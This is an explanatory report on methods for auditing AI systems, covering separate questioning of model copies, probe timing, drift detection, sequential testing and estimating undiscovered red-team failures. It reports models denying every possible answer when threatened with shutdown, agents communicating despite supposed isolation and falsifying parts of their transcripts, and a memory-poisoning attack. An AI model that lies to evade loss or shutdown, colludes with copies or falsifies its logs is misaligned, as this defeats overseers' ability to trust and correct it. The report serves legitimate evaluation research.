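Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues (1988) worked out a mathematical version of separate questioning in *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs*. In their model, two *provers* want a *verifier* to accept some statement, whether or not it is true. The provers have unlimited computing power and the verifier does not. The provers may agree on a strategy beforehand, but once the questions begin, they cannot exchange messages or see what the verifier asks the other.

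Ben-Or and colleagues compare the provers to two suspects who have worked hard on a joint alibi. The interrogator keeps them in separate rooms and asks random questions they cannot foresee. In their definition, the verifier must accept a true statement with probability above 2/3 and, whatever the provers do, accept a false one with probability below 1/3.

Their goal was to replace cryptography's unproven assumptions about which calculations are hard with a physical separation between the provers. In one of their examples, a bank customer proves their identity by inserting two cards into a machine that then stops the cards from communicating.

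A small example shows what separating the provers achieves. Four points are each joined by a line to the other three, making six lines. The provers claim they can colour the points with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. The claim is false, because with three colours two of the four points must match, and a line joins every pair.

The verifier sends each prover one question, as in the single-round proofs that Feige and Kilian (1994) studied:

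1. The verifier picks one of the six lines at random and asks the first prover for the colours of both ends.
2. It picks one of those two ends at random and asks the second prover for the colour of that point.
3. It rejects the claim if the first prover names the same colour twice, or if the provers disagree about the point that appeared in both questions.

The second prover sees only one point, so its strategy amounts to a list that gives each of the four points a colour. On any such list, at least one line has two ends of the same colour. The verifier picks that line with a probability of at least 1/6. The first prover must then name two different colours to avoid immediate rejection, so it contradicts the list at one end or both. The verifier has asked the second prover about a contradictory end with a probability of at least 1/2. The chance of catching the provers in one round is therefore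 at least:

1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12

Choosing answers at random does not help the provers, because a random strategy only picks one of these lists each time, and every list carries at least a 1/12 risk of getting caught. The chance that a false claim survives 13 rounds is therefore at most (11/12)¹³, or about 32%, which is just under the limit of 1/3. After 50 rounds, it is at most about 1.3%.

The two questions can expose a false claim only if no single prover sees both. A prover that sees both can always pass by naming red and blue for the two ends of the line, then repeating whichever colour it gave to the point in the second question. This also works if the questions arrive one after the other and the prover remembers its first answer.

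### Which assumptions fail for language models

Copies of a language model have the same training, so they might tend to tell the same story. The theory allows for this, since it already lets the provers agree on any strategy beforehand. The larger difficulty is that most lies can be consistent, unlike a lie about the four points. If every copy of the website agent blames a lack of memory, no contradiction will appear. The evaluators can ask how much memory the server had and when it ran out, since a false story needs more invented details as the questions get more specific. But no theorem guarantees a minimum chance of catching the lie.

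In the theory, honest provers also never make mistakes. Suppose two honest copies of a model contradicted each other by accident in 5% of rounds. A verifier who rejected them at the first contradiction would wrongly reject them about 49% of the time in a 13-round test. The verifier would instead have to count contradictions and distinguish the honest rate of 5% from the rate for a false claim, which is at least 8.3% (1/12). To catch a false claim 80% of the time while wrongly accusing honest copies only 5% of the time, the verifier would need roughly 300 rounds.

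The verifier in the colouring test also draws its questions at random from a complete list and compares colours exactly. Evaluators have to write their own questions, some of which the model may anticipate, and then decide whether two paragraphs of explanation conflict. *The MASK Benchmark* uses another language model for part of this work, and that model can also make mistakes.

### A guessing game with several endings

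Evaluators can avoid consistent lies by choosing a task in which a model cannot deny everything without contradicting itself. In *Lying to Win*, Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) did this with a version of Twenty Questions. They told a model to secretly choose one object from a short list, such as apple, banana, orange and pear, and to keep to that choice. They then asked yes-or-no questions about the object, such as whether it is edible.

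At the end, three to five objects still fitted the answers. The researchers cloned the conversation into one branch for each remaining object. In one branch they asked whether the chosen object was the apple, in another whether it was the banana, and so on. A model that has kept its choice should answer yes in exactly one branch. If it answers no in all of them, it has denied every object it could have chosen, even though each denial looks acceptable on its own.

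The researchers played the game under three conditions. In the first, they gave the model only the rules. In the second, they added that it would lose if the player identified its object. In the third, they threatened to shut it down if it lost. The models denied every object in the following shares of games:

| Model | Rules only | Model can lose | Threat of shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% |
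| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 1.28% | 26.72% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 0.32% | 42.00% |

Random variation is an unlikely explanation. Marioriyad and colleagues set the models to choose their most likely words, and no model denied every object when it had only the rules. The rules-only result also makes it unlikely that the models misunderstood the basic game. The threat may still have changed how they understood it, as the maths problems did in Nanda's example. A model might treat switching objects as a clever way to win, even though the rules forbid it. The researchers define deception as the contradiction itself, so their figures do not show what the models intended.

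The rates also depend heavily on one list. To keep the order of the objects from affecting the results, the researchers ran a game for every possible order. A list of five objects has far more orders than a list of three or four, so the only list of five, which contained planets, accounts for 120 of the 300 orders.

In this game, the model also had to write down its chosen object each time it replied, so evaluators could often catch a false denial in a single branch by comparing it with that record. They need a second branch if the model changes the record to match its denial. They would also need one in a test that leaves no record of the choice, which is closer to the situation of evaluators who can only read a system's replies.

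### Why agreement is weak evidence of honesty

When copies agree, the evaluators need to know how often lying copies would have agreed anyway. Suppose the website agent did not try, and each copy invents an excuse. Half the time it blames a lack of memory, 30% of the time outdated software and 20% of the time a slow network. If the copies choose independently, two of them give the same kind of excuse with a probability of:

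0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38

Two lying copies agree 38% of the time without any coordination. If the model instead blames memory 90% of the time and software 10% of the time, two lying copies agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Questioning more copies helps much less in this second case. Five lying copies all give the same excuse 59% of the time, compared with 3.4% in the first case.

To see how much the evaluators learn, suppose that two honest copies agree 95% of the time, and that the evaluators begin with a 50% estimate that the agent is honest. Their estimate should change as follows:

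| Kinds of excuse | Two lying copies agree | Chance of honesty if the copies agree | Chance of honesty if they contradict each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three (50%, 30%, 20%) | 38% | 71% | 7% |
| Two (90%, 10%) | 82% | 54% | 22% |

A contradiction is much stronger evidence than agreement here, but only because honest copies rarely contradict each other. If honest copies agreed only 80% of the time, a contradiction in the second case would be slightly more common among them than among lying copies. Evaluators should therefore ask similar questions of copies that have no reason to lie, as Marioriyad and colleagues did when they gave their models only the rules.

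The 38% and 82% correspond to a measure that researchers already use for people and models, the probability that two randomly chosen players pick the same option. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) call it the coordination index in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*. To compare questions that offer different numbers of options, they multiply it by that number, so random choices would score 1. The first invented case scores 1.14 and the second 1.64.

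Aharon and colleagues tested more than 20 models and found that they often coordinate without communicating at least as well as people do. When the instructions were to pick an answer, with no mention of matching, the main group of models agreed more often than the human participants did. Models from the same family agreed more than a mixed group because their answers were less varied. People did clearly better on some questions that depended on culture. Giving a model more time to reason did not improve its coordination. An informal experiment in 2025 found that copies of one model can sometimes match their answers without communicating. Evaluators should expect some lying copies to agree even when they are perfectly isolated.

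Agreement is also weak evidence that an answer is true. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared each model's most likely answer to a factual question with 15 randomly sampled answers to the same question. They call an error *self-consistent* if all 16 answers are wrong and mean the same thing. Larger models made fewer errors that varied between tries, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

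The researchers also tested a method that treats varied answers as a sign of error. They scored it by how often it ranked a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The method scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied, but only between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors. The models date from 2024, so the exact scores may not apply to current models, but a method that looks only for variation cannot detect an error that a model repeats in every answer.

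A different model may help catch such errors. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one in only 9.6% of cases. Evaluators who want to check a fact should therefore consider asking a second model as well as a second copy. The second model is less useful for checking the website agent's reasons, because it did not do the work and can judge only from the log.

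### Cross-examining one conversation

*LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) looks for contradictions by questioning the same language model at length, as lawyers often do with a witness. One model, the examiner, receives a claim from another, the examinee, and asks questions about it. The examiner can follow up on the answers for up to five turns before deciding whether the claim is correct. In one example, the examinee claims that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. Under questioning, it names Hymenaeus as the god of marriage and Hera as a goddess of marriage, and the examiner rejects the original claim.

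The method detected more than 70% of incorrect claims, and more than 80% of the claims it rejected were incorrect. These results come from early models such as GPT-3 and the first ChatGPT, and they concern mistakes, not lies. The examinee sees its earlier answers throughout, so a lying model could keep its story consistent, as the single prover does with the colours. An honest but mistaken model has no reason to protect its claim, which may be why a single conversation can expose many errors. The examiner can also adapt each question to the previous answer.

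More recently, researchers have tried to make the questions more precise. In *Cross-Examiner* (Villa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a program breaks a model's explanation of its own answer into short statements, turns some of them into yes-or-no questions and predicts how the model should answer if it is consistent. In one example, a Jewish guest at a charity dinner is donating items and a Sikh guest is handing out flyers. When asked who is giving, the model chooses the Sikh guest, although its explanation says that the Jewish guest is giving items. The program then asks whether donating items counts as giving. The model's choice implies that the answer is no, so a yes would expose the contradiction.

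Good follow-up questions are difficult to generate. In a test with 20 starting questions, the best version of the program produced a top-rated follow-up 45% of the time and nothing usable 30% of the time. A language model alone produced top-rated follow-ups at most 38.3% of the time. Villa and colleagues also caution that a consistent explanation may not be the real reason for the answer.

Evaluators could combine the two approaches by sending the original question and each follow-up to separate copies. The copies could not then adjust later answers to protect earlier ones. But a follow-up that quotes the first copy's explanation would reveal part of its account to the second copy, so the evaluators would have to write questions that make sense without the quotation.

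### Checking that the copies are isolated

All of this depends on the copies being isolated, which evaluators can easily assume without checking. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with a large number of AI agents that were supposed to work separately. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 of the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. This shows that evaluators cannot infer isolation from the design of a test. It is not evidence that copies would coordinate their answers under questioning, because nobody was questioning these agents to compare their answers.

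The agents' own records may not show whether two copies had contact, either. Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined. Evaluators who want to confirm that there was no contact therefore need records that the copies cannot change.

Information can also pass between copies in more ordinary ways. If the shop's assistant saves notes about each complaint, the copy that talks to Laura might read what another copy told Daniel. Or an evaluator might mention one copy's answer while questioning the other.

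Evaluators can check whether the copies are isolated by giving each one a different invented detail, such as a made-up project name, and searching for it in the other copies' answers and files. If the detail turns up, the copies are not isolated, but if it doesn't, they may still have exchanged other information.

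## Timing and order of probes

Evaluators who question isolated copies try to keep one probe from affecting another. In other tests, they look for such effects or for changes in the system over time. *Simultaneous* probes run at the same time, so that both run against the same model version and safeguards. With *staggered* probes, evaluators run one after another in a set order and use the later one to check what the earlier one changed. *Repeated* probes send the same input over days or weeks to detect changes in the system.

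### Simultaneous probes

If two evaluators send Daniel's and Laura's complaints at the same moment, the shop cannot update its assistant between them. But a company may run several versions at once. In March and April 2026, Anthropic made three changes to its programming tool, Claude Code, that worsened its performance. According to Anthropic, each change reached a different part of the traffic on a different schedule. Two people testing the tool in the same minute might therefore have used different versions.

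Faults in a provider's computers can have the same effect. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) mention bugs that degraded up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025 and went unnoticed for weeks. If each request independently had a 16% chance of being affected, such a fault would affect exactly one of two simultaneous probes in about 27% of pairs (2 × 0.16 × 0.84).

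Over many pairs, the fault would affect Daniel's message about as often as Laura's, so its effects would mostly cancel out. They would not if one evaluator always sent Laura's message from the same account and the company had put that account on the worse version. The evaluators should therefore choose at random who sends which message in each pair.

Simultaneous probes give no information about what the system will do next month, or about how one conversation affects a later one.

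### Staggered probes and memory

Several AI assistants now keep notes about a user from one conversation to the next. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that these systems usually store the notes as text and add them to the start of each new conversation. An earlier probe can therefore change the answer to a later one even if the evaluator starts a new conversation.

Pulipaka and colleagues gave 18 models a set of notes about a person, followed by a question. Some questions tested *leakage*, in which notes about one part of a person's life distort an answer about another. Others tested *sycophancy*, here meaning that the model sides with a belief in the notes when the question calls for an objective answer. The median failure rate was 53% for leakage and 97.8% for sycophancy.

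These rates are a poor guide to how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers searched for combinations of notes and questions that made models fail and counted a failure if any one of three replies was bad. As a control, they swapped the notes at random between the leakage questions. Failures fell by a factor of between 2 and 12, which is good evidence that the content of the notes caused most of them. *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026), another study of memory, includes a simpler control, in which models answer the same questions without any memory.

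Evaluators of the shop's assistant could use both controls. Suppose the first evaluator, writing as Daniel, mentions that he is a lawyer. A week later, the second evaluator uses the same account to ask about returning a pair of shoes and gets an unusually generous answer. Without a control, the evaluators could not tell whether the answer was generous because of the note, an update during the week, or chance. The second evaluator should send the shoe question at the same time from two other accounts, one with no history and one where the earlier customer mentioned a different job. The evaluators would also need to repeat the sequence with new accounts.

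Staggered probes matter most when the first probe leaves no visible sign of trouble. *MemHarmBench* (2026) describes an attack in which an AI agent reads a note containing a malicious instruction and stores the instruction in its memory. The instruction stays there even after the note is gone, and can affect later sessions. An evaluator who checked only the session in which the agent read the note could miss the damage. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) cites several demonstrations of such failures but cautions that these do not establish how often the failures occur in deployed systems.

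Sometimes the delay itself causes the failure. One of the three changes to Claude Code was supposed to clear the model's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session, which made Claude "seem forgetful and repetitive" (Anthropic, quoted in Willison, 2026). A test that ran without a break would not have triggered the bug, however many times the evaluators repeated it.

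### Repeated probes and silent updates

Companies can change a model without telling its users. *Model drift* is a shift in a system's outputs with no update visible to the people who rely on it. According to *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), such a shift takes between 24 hours and several weeks to notice because the system keeps working and produces no error messages.

To find out how often this happens, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months. An endpoint is one model as one provider offers it. Every hour they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to its most likely first tokens. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared each set of 24 readings with the next 24 and flagged only very large jumps.

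They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected models with published weights, which users might expect to stay the same. They found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints and 2.2 per endpoint per year at the provider Fireworks. Nobody confirmed the changes. Two providers declined to give details, though one said it makes changes regularly, and two others did not reply.

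If changes came at random at the average rate, an endpoint would have about a 3% chance of changing during a two-week test and a 35% chance of changing in the six months between two reports. Providers differ so much that evaluators should treat these figures as a reason to check for changes, not as a forecast for any particular system.

Many providers do not reveal token probabilities, so Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues developed a method that needs only the model's answers. They look for prompts on which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied, so the model can give either one even with the randomness setting at zero. A tiny change to the model can break the tie, and the model then gives the same token every time. They sent a few of these prompts to 53 endpoints every day for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. One provider's public log confirmed one of the eight, a large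 change in which the provider had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

Neither method shows what caused a change or whether it matters. A new first token after "x" gives the shop's evaluators a reason to run their pairs again before comparing new results with old ones, but it doesn't show whether answers about vouchers have changed. The checks are cheap enough to run all the time. Hourly checks with the 2025 method would cost about $0.14 a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

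Such monitoring can also miss changes that users notice. The faults in Claude Code were in the software around the model, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that they did not affect the API or the model's weights, so a monitor connected to the API would have missed them. Anthropic's own tests did not reproduce the problems at first either. Evaluators who care about a product therefore have to send at least some of their repeated probes through it.

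The interval between probes limits what they can detect. In August 2025, a faulty update lowered the quality of some of Claude Opus 4.1's answers for 56.5 hours, according to a notice that Willison (2025) quotes. A weekly check would have had about a one-in-three chance of falling in that period (56.5 out of 168 hours), and even then might have returned a normal answer. A daily check would have fallen in it two or three times.

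### Carry-over and the crossover design

Evaluators sometimes have to run two probes on the same instance or account because setting up a new one is slow or real customers ask several things in a row. The earlier probe may affect the later one. Evaluators can mistake this *carry-over* for a difference between the probes.

Suppose probe A makes the assistant fail 20% of the time, whether it is run first or second. Probe B makes the assistant fail 30% of the time when run first but 50% when run after A. Evaluators who always run A and then B see failure rates of 20% and 50% and conclude that B is 30 points worse. Only 10 of those points come from B itself, and the other 20 are carry-over from A.

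In a *crossover design*, which is common in drug trials, half of the trials run A then B and the other half run B then A. The evaluators assign the order at random and start each trial with a fresh account. In this example they would get:

| Order | A fails | B fails | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A then B | 20% | 50% | 30 points |
| B then A | 20% | 30% | 10 points |

Averaging the two gaps gives 20 points, which still includes half of the carry-over, because averaging does not remove an effect that one probe has on the other but not the reverse. The average would be correct if coming second made both probes worse by the same amount. For example, if A also failed 20 points more often in second place, the gap in the bottom row would be −10 points, and the average of 30 and −10 would be 10, the correct gap.

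The evaluators can get an unbiased answer by using only the first probe in each trial, since nothing preceded it, and comparing 30% with 20%. This discards half the data and loses the advantage of pairing, because the two results now come from different trials. They would need roughly 290 trials in each order for an 80% chance of detecting the 10-point gap at the usual 5% threshold. Detecting the 20-point carry-over, by comparing B in first place with B in second, would take only about 93 trials in each order.

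The table also doesn't show whether A in particular makes B worse or whether any earlier conversation would. A third group of trials, in which B follows a neutral question, would distinguish between these two possibilities.

Drug trials often leave a gap between treatments so that the first can wear off. Waiting doesn't help with an AI system that has stored a note, since the note may stay until someone deletes it. But evaluators can often start an identical copy of the system that has never seen A. If they only want to compare A with B, separate copies are simpler than a crossover. The crossover is useful when they cannot get fresh copies for every probe, or when they want to measure the carry-over.

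### Choosing the next probe after seeing a result

In *adaptive probing*, the second evaluator chooses a question after seeing the first evaluator's result. If Laura gets no voucher, the second evaluator might try another woman's name, or ask the assistant directly who qualifies. This is an efficient way to find failures, and many practitioners already work this way. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) notes that practitioners often use only 10 to 50 test cases and decide which to add as they go.

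The results are harder to interpret than those of a fixed plan because the share of probes that fail does not estimate how often the system fails in general. The same is true of the targeted search for chess positions that Leela misjudged.

A result also cannot serve as independent evidence for an idea that it suggested. Suppose the evaluators compare 20 customer traits, none of which affects the assistant. If the comparisons are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes the usual 5% threshold. If an evaluator then retests that trait and pools the original result with the new ones, the combined result is biased toward finding an effect. The simplest remedy is to use the first result only to choose the question, then answer it with new pairs.

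Deciding when to stop causes a related problem. Suppose a system fails exactly 5% of the time, which the evaluators consider acceptable. If they run 50 probes and then test once whether the number of failures is surprisingly high for a 5% failure rate, the chance of a false alarm is about 3.8% at the conventional threshold. If they instead repeat the test after every probe and stop as soon as the result looks significant, the chance rises to about 11%, because each test is another chance for random failures to look significant. Zhou and colleagues point out that a false alarm becomes certain if there is no limit on the number of probes.

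Repeated monitoring has the same problem. A weekly test with a 5% false alarm rate would raise at least one false alarm in 93% of years, if the weekly results were independent.

Some stopping rules are safer because they do not depend on getting a particular answer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published a tool called optstop that ends part of an evaluation when the estimate of a model's performance is precise enough or has stopped changing. AISI's *Optimal stopping* reports that the tool saved between 57% and 97% of the planned runs without affecting the scores. Optstop requires the tasks to come in random order, since several easy tasks at the start would bias an early estimate. It also needs more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, because evaluators may be looking for a single rare success. Such a rule reduces the number of runs needed to measure a score, but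 evaluators who want to declare that a system has failed its standard still need to control false alarms.

### Evidence that allows stopping at any time

*Anytime-valid testing* keeps the false alarm rate below a chosen limit no matter when the evaluators stop testing. Zhou and colleagues explain it as a series of bets against the claim that the system meets its standard.

Suppose the evaluators tolerate a failure rate of 5% and want to detect a rate of 15%. They start with an evidence score of 1. After each probe, they multiply the score by the probability of that result at a 15% failure rate, divided by its probability at a 5% rate:

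- failure: 0.15 / 0.05 = 3
- pass: 0.85 / 0.95 ≈ 0.895

If the system really fails 5% of the time, the average multiplier is:

0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 0.895 ≈ 1

The score is then like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 in a fair game. The gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching $20, because otherwise the game would pay out more than $1 on average. The general form of this result is Ville's inequality. Evaluators who raise the alarm when the score reaches 20 therefore have at most a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, even if they check after every probe and continue for as long as they like.

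After 14 probes with four failures and ten passes, the score is:

3⁴ × 0.895¹⁰ ≈ 27

This score is above 20, so they can stop and report that the system does not meet the standard. If they had reached 14 probes with only three failures, the score would have been about 8, and they could have continued probing without any penalty for checking the score early.

This freedom weakens the statistical guarantee. If the evaluators had fixed the number of probes at 14 in advance, an ordinary test of the same results would have given a p-value of about 0.004. The score of 27 guarantees only that the probability of a false alarm this strong is at most 1/27, or about 0.037.

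The choice of 15% also affects whether the score grows. If the true failure rate is 15%, the evaluators need around 43 probes to reach a score of 20. The score tends to grow only when the true rate is above about 9%. At 8%, the system is still worse than the evaluators tolerate, but the score tends to shrink because failures are too rare to make up for the passes. Zhou and colleagues therefore also let the evaluators revise the 15% as they go, using only earlier results. Another version spreads the bet over many possible starting points, since an evaluator may need several attempts to find a weakness. Combining the two detected the most failures among the adaptive methods they compared.

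One test of these methods used a system that relies on a language model to extract facts about patients' lives, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but only 58% of the time in its worst category. An automated evaluator that was not given the categories learned to concentrate on the system's weakest ones, and rejected the claim that the system was at least 83% accurate in every category.

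Two evaluators who adapt to each other's results can choose what to test next based on everything they have seen so far, but they must choose a *kind* of request and draw an example of it at random. They are testing the claim that no sufficiently common kind of request fails too often, and one carefully written trick question is not a fair sample of any kind. They must also count every result.

The evaluators should also agree on a single score. If each keeps a separate score and they raise the alarm when either reaches 20, the chance of a false alarm can almost double. To avoid this, they can multiply all their results into one score in order of arrival, or average their two scores and raise the alarm when the average reaches 20.

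A score that stays below 20 does not show that the system is safe. Zhou and colleagues add a second test, and the system passes the audit if this test rejects the hypothesis that the evaluators' strategy would eventually find a failure. In their simulations, audits with a fixed plan often passed systems that had a real weakness, because the plan was poor at finding it. They prove that a pass is reliable evidence of a robust system only in the long run, and only if the strategy is certain to find a weakness when one exists.

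Related methods cover other kinds of probes. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) compares a model's outputs with those of an earlier version and controls false alarms, so it suits repeated probes. *Sequential fairness auditing with limited output access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) applies sequential testing to fairness audits by outsiders who can send few queries, and allows for differences too small to matter.

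Anytime-valid testing leaves other timing problems. Zhou and colleagues assume that the system's score on a given input does not depend on earlier probes or change over time. If there is carry-over between probes, the evidence might reach 20 because the evaluators' first questions caused the assistant to fail later ones, even though it would have treated separate customers acceptably. If the company updates the model halfway through, the accumulated evidence combines results from two systems. Evaluators who detect an update should reset the evidence to 1, since failures of the old version are not evidence against the new one.

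## How much a second evaluator adds

Suppose two teams look for failures in the shop's assistant, and each team alone would find 55% of them. Together they could find anywhere from 55% to 100%, depending on how many of the same failures both teams find.

*Coverage* is the share of a system's failures that at least one evaluator finds. *Overlap* is the number of failures that both find. Two evaluators are *independent* if a failure that one finds is no more and no less likely than any other to be found by the second. An independent second team would find 55% of the 45% that the first team missed, which raises coverage to about 80%:

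1 − 0.45 × 0.45 ≈ 0.80

*Context Engineering* (2026), a guide to working with AI tools, includes a calculation for two reviewers of the same work. By that calculation, a second team adds nothing if it repeats the first team's tests, but it can add more than an independent team would if it concentrates on what the first team neglected.

The calculation assumes that someone knows the 55%, which would require knowing how many failures the assistant has. Evaluators can estimate that total from the overlap between the failures two teams find.

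### Counting what nobody found

Biologists can estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two catches. *The Undiscovered* (Geer, 2015), a column on measuring computer security, gives an example. A biologist catches 41 frogs in a pond, bands them and releases them. A week later, the biologist catches 62 frogs, and six have bands. If the second catch is a fair sample, the banded share of the catch (6 out of 62) should be about the same as the banded share of all the frogs in the pond (41 out of the total). The pond therefore holds about 424 frogs (41 × 62 / 6).

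This method is called *capture-recapture*. If two evaluators find n₁ and n₂ failures, and m of these are the same, then:

total failures ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Here are two invented cases in which the teams find the same number of failures but overlap to different degrees:

| | Large overlap | Small overlap |
|---|---|---|
| First team's failures | 24 | 24 |
| Second team's failures | 20 | 20 |
| Failures in common | 12 | 4 |
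| Different failures in all | 32 | 40 |
| Estimated total | 40 | 120 |
| Estimated unfound | 8 | 80 |
| Estimated coverage | 80% | 33% |

The teams with the small overlap produce a longer list, but that doesn't mean their search was more thorough. The second team found only a sixth of the failures that the first team had found. If it also found about a sixth of the failures the first team missed, most of those are still undiscovered. With the large overlap, the second team found half of the failures that the first team had found, so the 20 it found are probably about half of the total.

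Geer became interested in the method because he wanted to know whether security holes in software are sparse or dense. Removing one hole out of six makes a program noticeably safer, but removing one out of six thousand does not. The shop's decision similarly depends on how many failures remain undiscovered. If there are eight, it could reasonably fix the 32 it knows about and continue testing, but if there are 80, it might do better to redesign the assistant.

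Small overlaps give very uncertain estimates. If the teams had found three of the same failures instead of four, the estimated total would be 160, and with five it would be 96. Even if all the method's assumptions hold, the 95% range for the total runs from about 60 to 400 in the second case, compared with 33 to 60 in the first. Geer recommends a corrected formula that adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result. It lowers the estimates to 377 frogs for the pond and 104 failures for the second case.

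The same lists also help the shop decide whether to hire a third team. *Multi-Agent Screening* (Chang and Zhang, 2026) shows that if the evaluators are interchangeable, the next one adds on average at most the number of items that exactly one evaluator found, divided by the number of evaluators. This limit is 10 failures in the first case (20 / 2) and 18 in the second (36 / 2). A third team cannot be expected to add more than the second did, because anything new after two teams would also have been new after one. The limit does not apply to a team that works differently from the first two.

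Software engineers have used capture-recapture for decades. Geer traces the idea to a 1993 paper by Vander Wiel and Votta, who treated each reviewer's list of faults in a software design as a separate catch from the same pond. Geer proposed hiring three or more teams to attack the same software independently, and knew of nobody who had used the method to count undiscovered security holes.

Six searches of the web and research preprints found no published use of capture-recapture on the results of AI red-teaming. The closest work, Chang and Zhang's paper, concerns AI agents that screen documents for a human expert. The method's accuracy for failures of an AI system is therefore unknown.

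### Why the estimate is usually too low

Capture-recapture assumes that every animal is equally likely to be caught, but some failures of an AI system are much easier to find than others. Suppose the assistant has 20 easy failures, each of which a team has a 90% chance of finding, and 80 hard ones, each with a 10% chance. Two teams that never communicate would each expect to find 26 failures (18 easy and 8 hard), with 17 in common. The estimated total is 26 × 26 / 17 ≈ 40, but the true number is 100. Most of the overlap comes from the easy failures, so the teams appear to have found nearly everything.

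Vander Wiel and Votta's remedy was to group faults by difficulty and estimate each group separately. On average, this works in the example, since 18 × 18 / 16.2 = 20 and 8 × 8 / 0.8 = 80. But the expected overlap among the hard failures is less than one, so in many cases the teams would share no hard failures and couldn't make an estimate for that group. Each group must be large enough for at least two reviewers to find some of the same faults in it.

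A shared blind spot has a more extreme effect. If the assistant has another 60 failures that occur only in Spanish, and both teams write only in English, these failures don't change any of the numbers in the table. The estimate can cover only failures that at least one team had some chance of finding.

Chang and Zhang therefore treat the estimate as a minimum. In their hypothetical example, three AI reviewers recommend 200 of 1,000 papers submitted to a conference, and human experts accept 120 of the 200. Among the accepted papers that the third reviewer did not recommend, the first reviewer alone recommended 30, the second alone recommended 30, and both recommended 6. The three reviewers missed at least 30 × 30 / 6 = 150 acceptable papers, so they found at most 44% of all acceptable papers. This minimum holds as long as reviewers are no less likely to recommend a paper that another reviewer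 recommended.

Teams that divide the work break that condition, and the estimate can then be too high. Suppose the teams with four failures in common had mostly tested different subjects:

| | First team | Second team | In common | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 20 | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| Deliveries | 4 | 18 | 2 | 36 |
| Both subjects together | 24 | 20 | 4 | 120 |

Separate estimates total 56 failures, less than half the combined figure. Neither is reliable with only two failures in common, but they show that a small overlap can mean the teams looked in different places, rather than that many failures remain.

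If the company fixes failures between the two tests, the estimate will also be too high, because the second team cannot find the failures that were fixed. For that situation, Geer describes a different method, based on how much less the second search finds. If one hunt removes 78 frogs from a pond and a second hunt of the same length catches 57, the catch has fallen by 27%, so the first hunt probably removed about 27% of the frogs, which means the pond started with about 290. For this method to work on an AI system, the two searches would have to involve equal skill and effort, and the fixes could not introduce new failures.

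Chang and Zhang show that unless we assume something about how the reviewers' choices are related, we can find out how much they missed only by checking what they did not select. In their example, experts could read a random 192 of the 800 papers that no reviewer recommended and estimate the number of missed papers to within 50 either way with 95% confidence. The shop could likewise check a random sample of the customer conversations that neither team marked as failures. This would reveal failures in the records that both teams overlooked, but not failures triggered only by questions nobody has asked yet.

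### What counts as the same failure

Evaluators have to judge whether two failures match, whereas a biologist can see whether a frog has a band. Suppose one team reports that the assistant gives vouchers to men but not to women, and the other reports that it offers free delivery only to men. If they count these as one failure, the overlap grows and the estimated total falls. If they count every conversation as a separate failure, there is no overlap and the formula can't give an estimate.

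Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, with records of about 5,000 sessions in which people used AI coding agents. A language model described the failures, and software grouped similar descriptions into 538 kinds of failure. They also suggest a more practical rule, which counts a failure as new if the fixes for earlier failures would not prevent it. By this rule, the voucher and delivery reports describe the same failure if one change to the assistant would fix both.

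Evaluators can also disagree about whether anything failed. For the ARIA 0.1 pilot, NIST (2025) asked annotators whether applications had broken their rules by giving out prohibited information or withholding permitted information. In one set of 741 judgements, the annotators answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and could not tell in the other 111. Two teams that handle unclear cases differently will have fewer failures in common, even if they saw the same behaviour.

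Li and colleagues estimate the probability that the next session will show a new kind of failure, rather than the total number of failures. In their data, this probability began at around 15% and fell slowly. Their method needed about 3,000 sessions on average to confirm that it was below 10%. The estimate helps a company decide whether to release a product, since it reflects what users would encounter. But it requires a random sample of ordinary use, or one that differs from a random sample in a known way, and red-teamers usually provide neither. It also gives almost no weight to extremely rare failures, however harmful.

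### When neither team finds anything

If neither team finds anything, there is no overlap to use. The evaluators can still ask how likely the teams would have been to find something if the system were unsafe.

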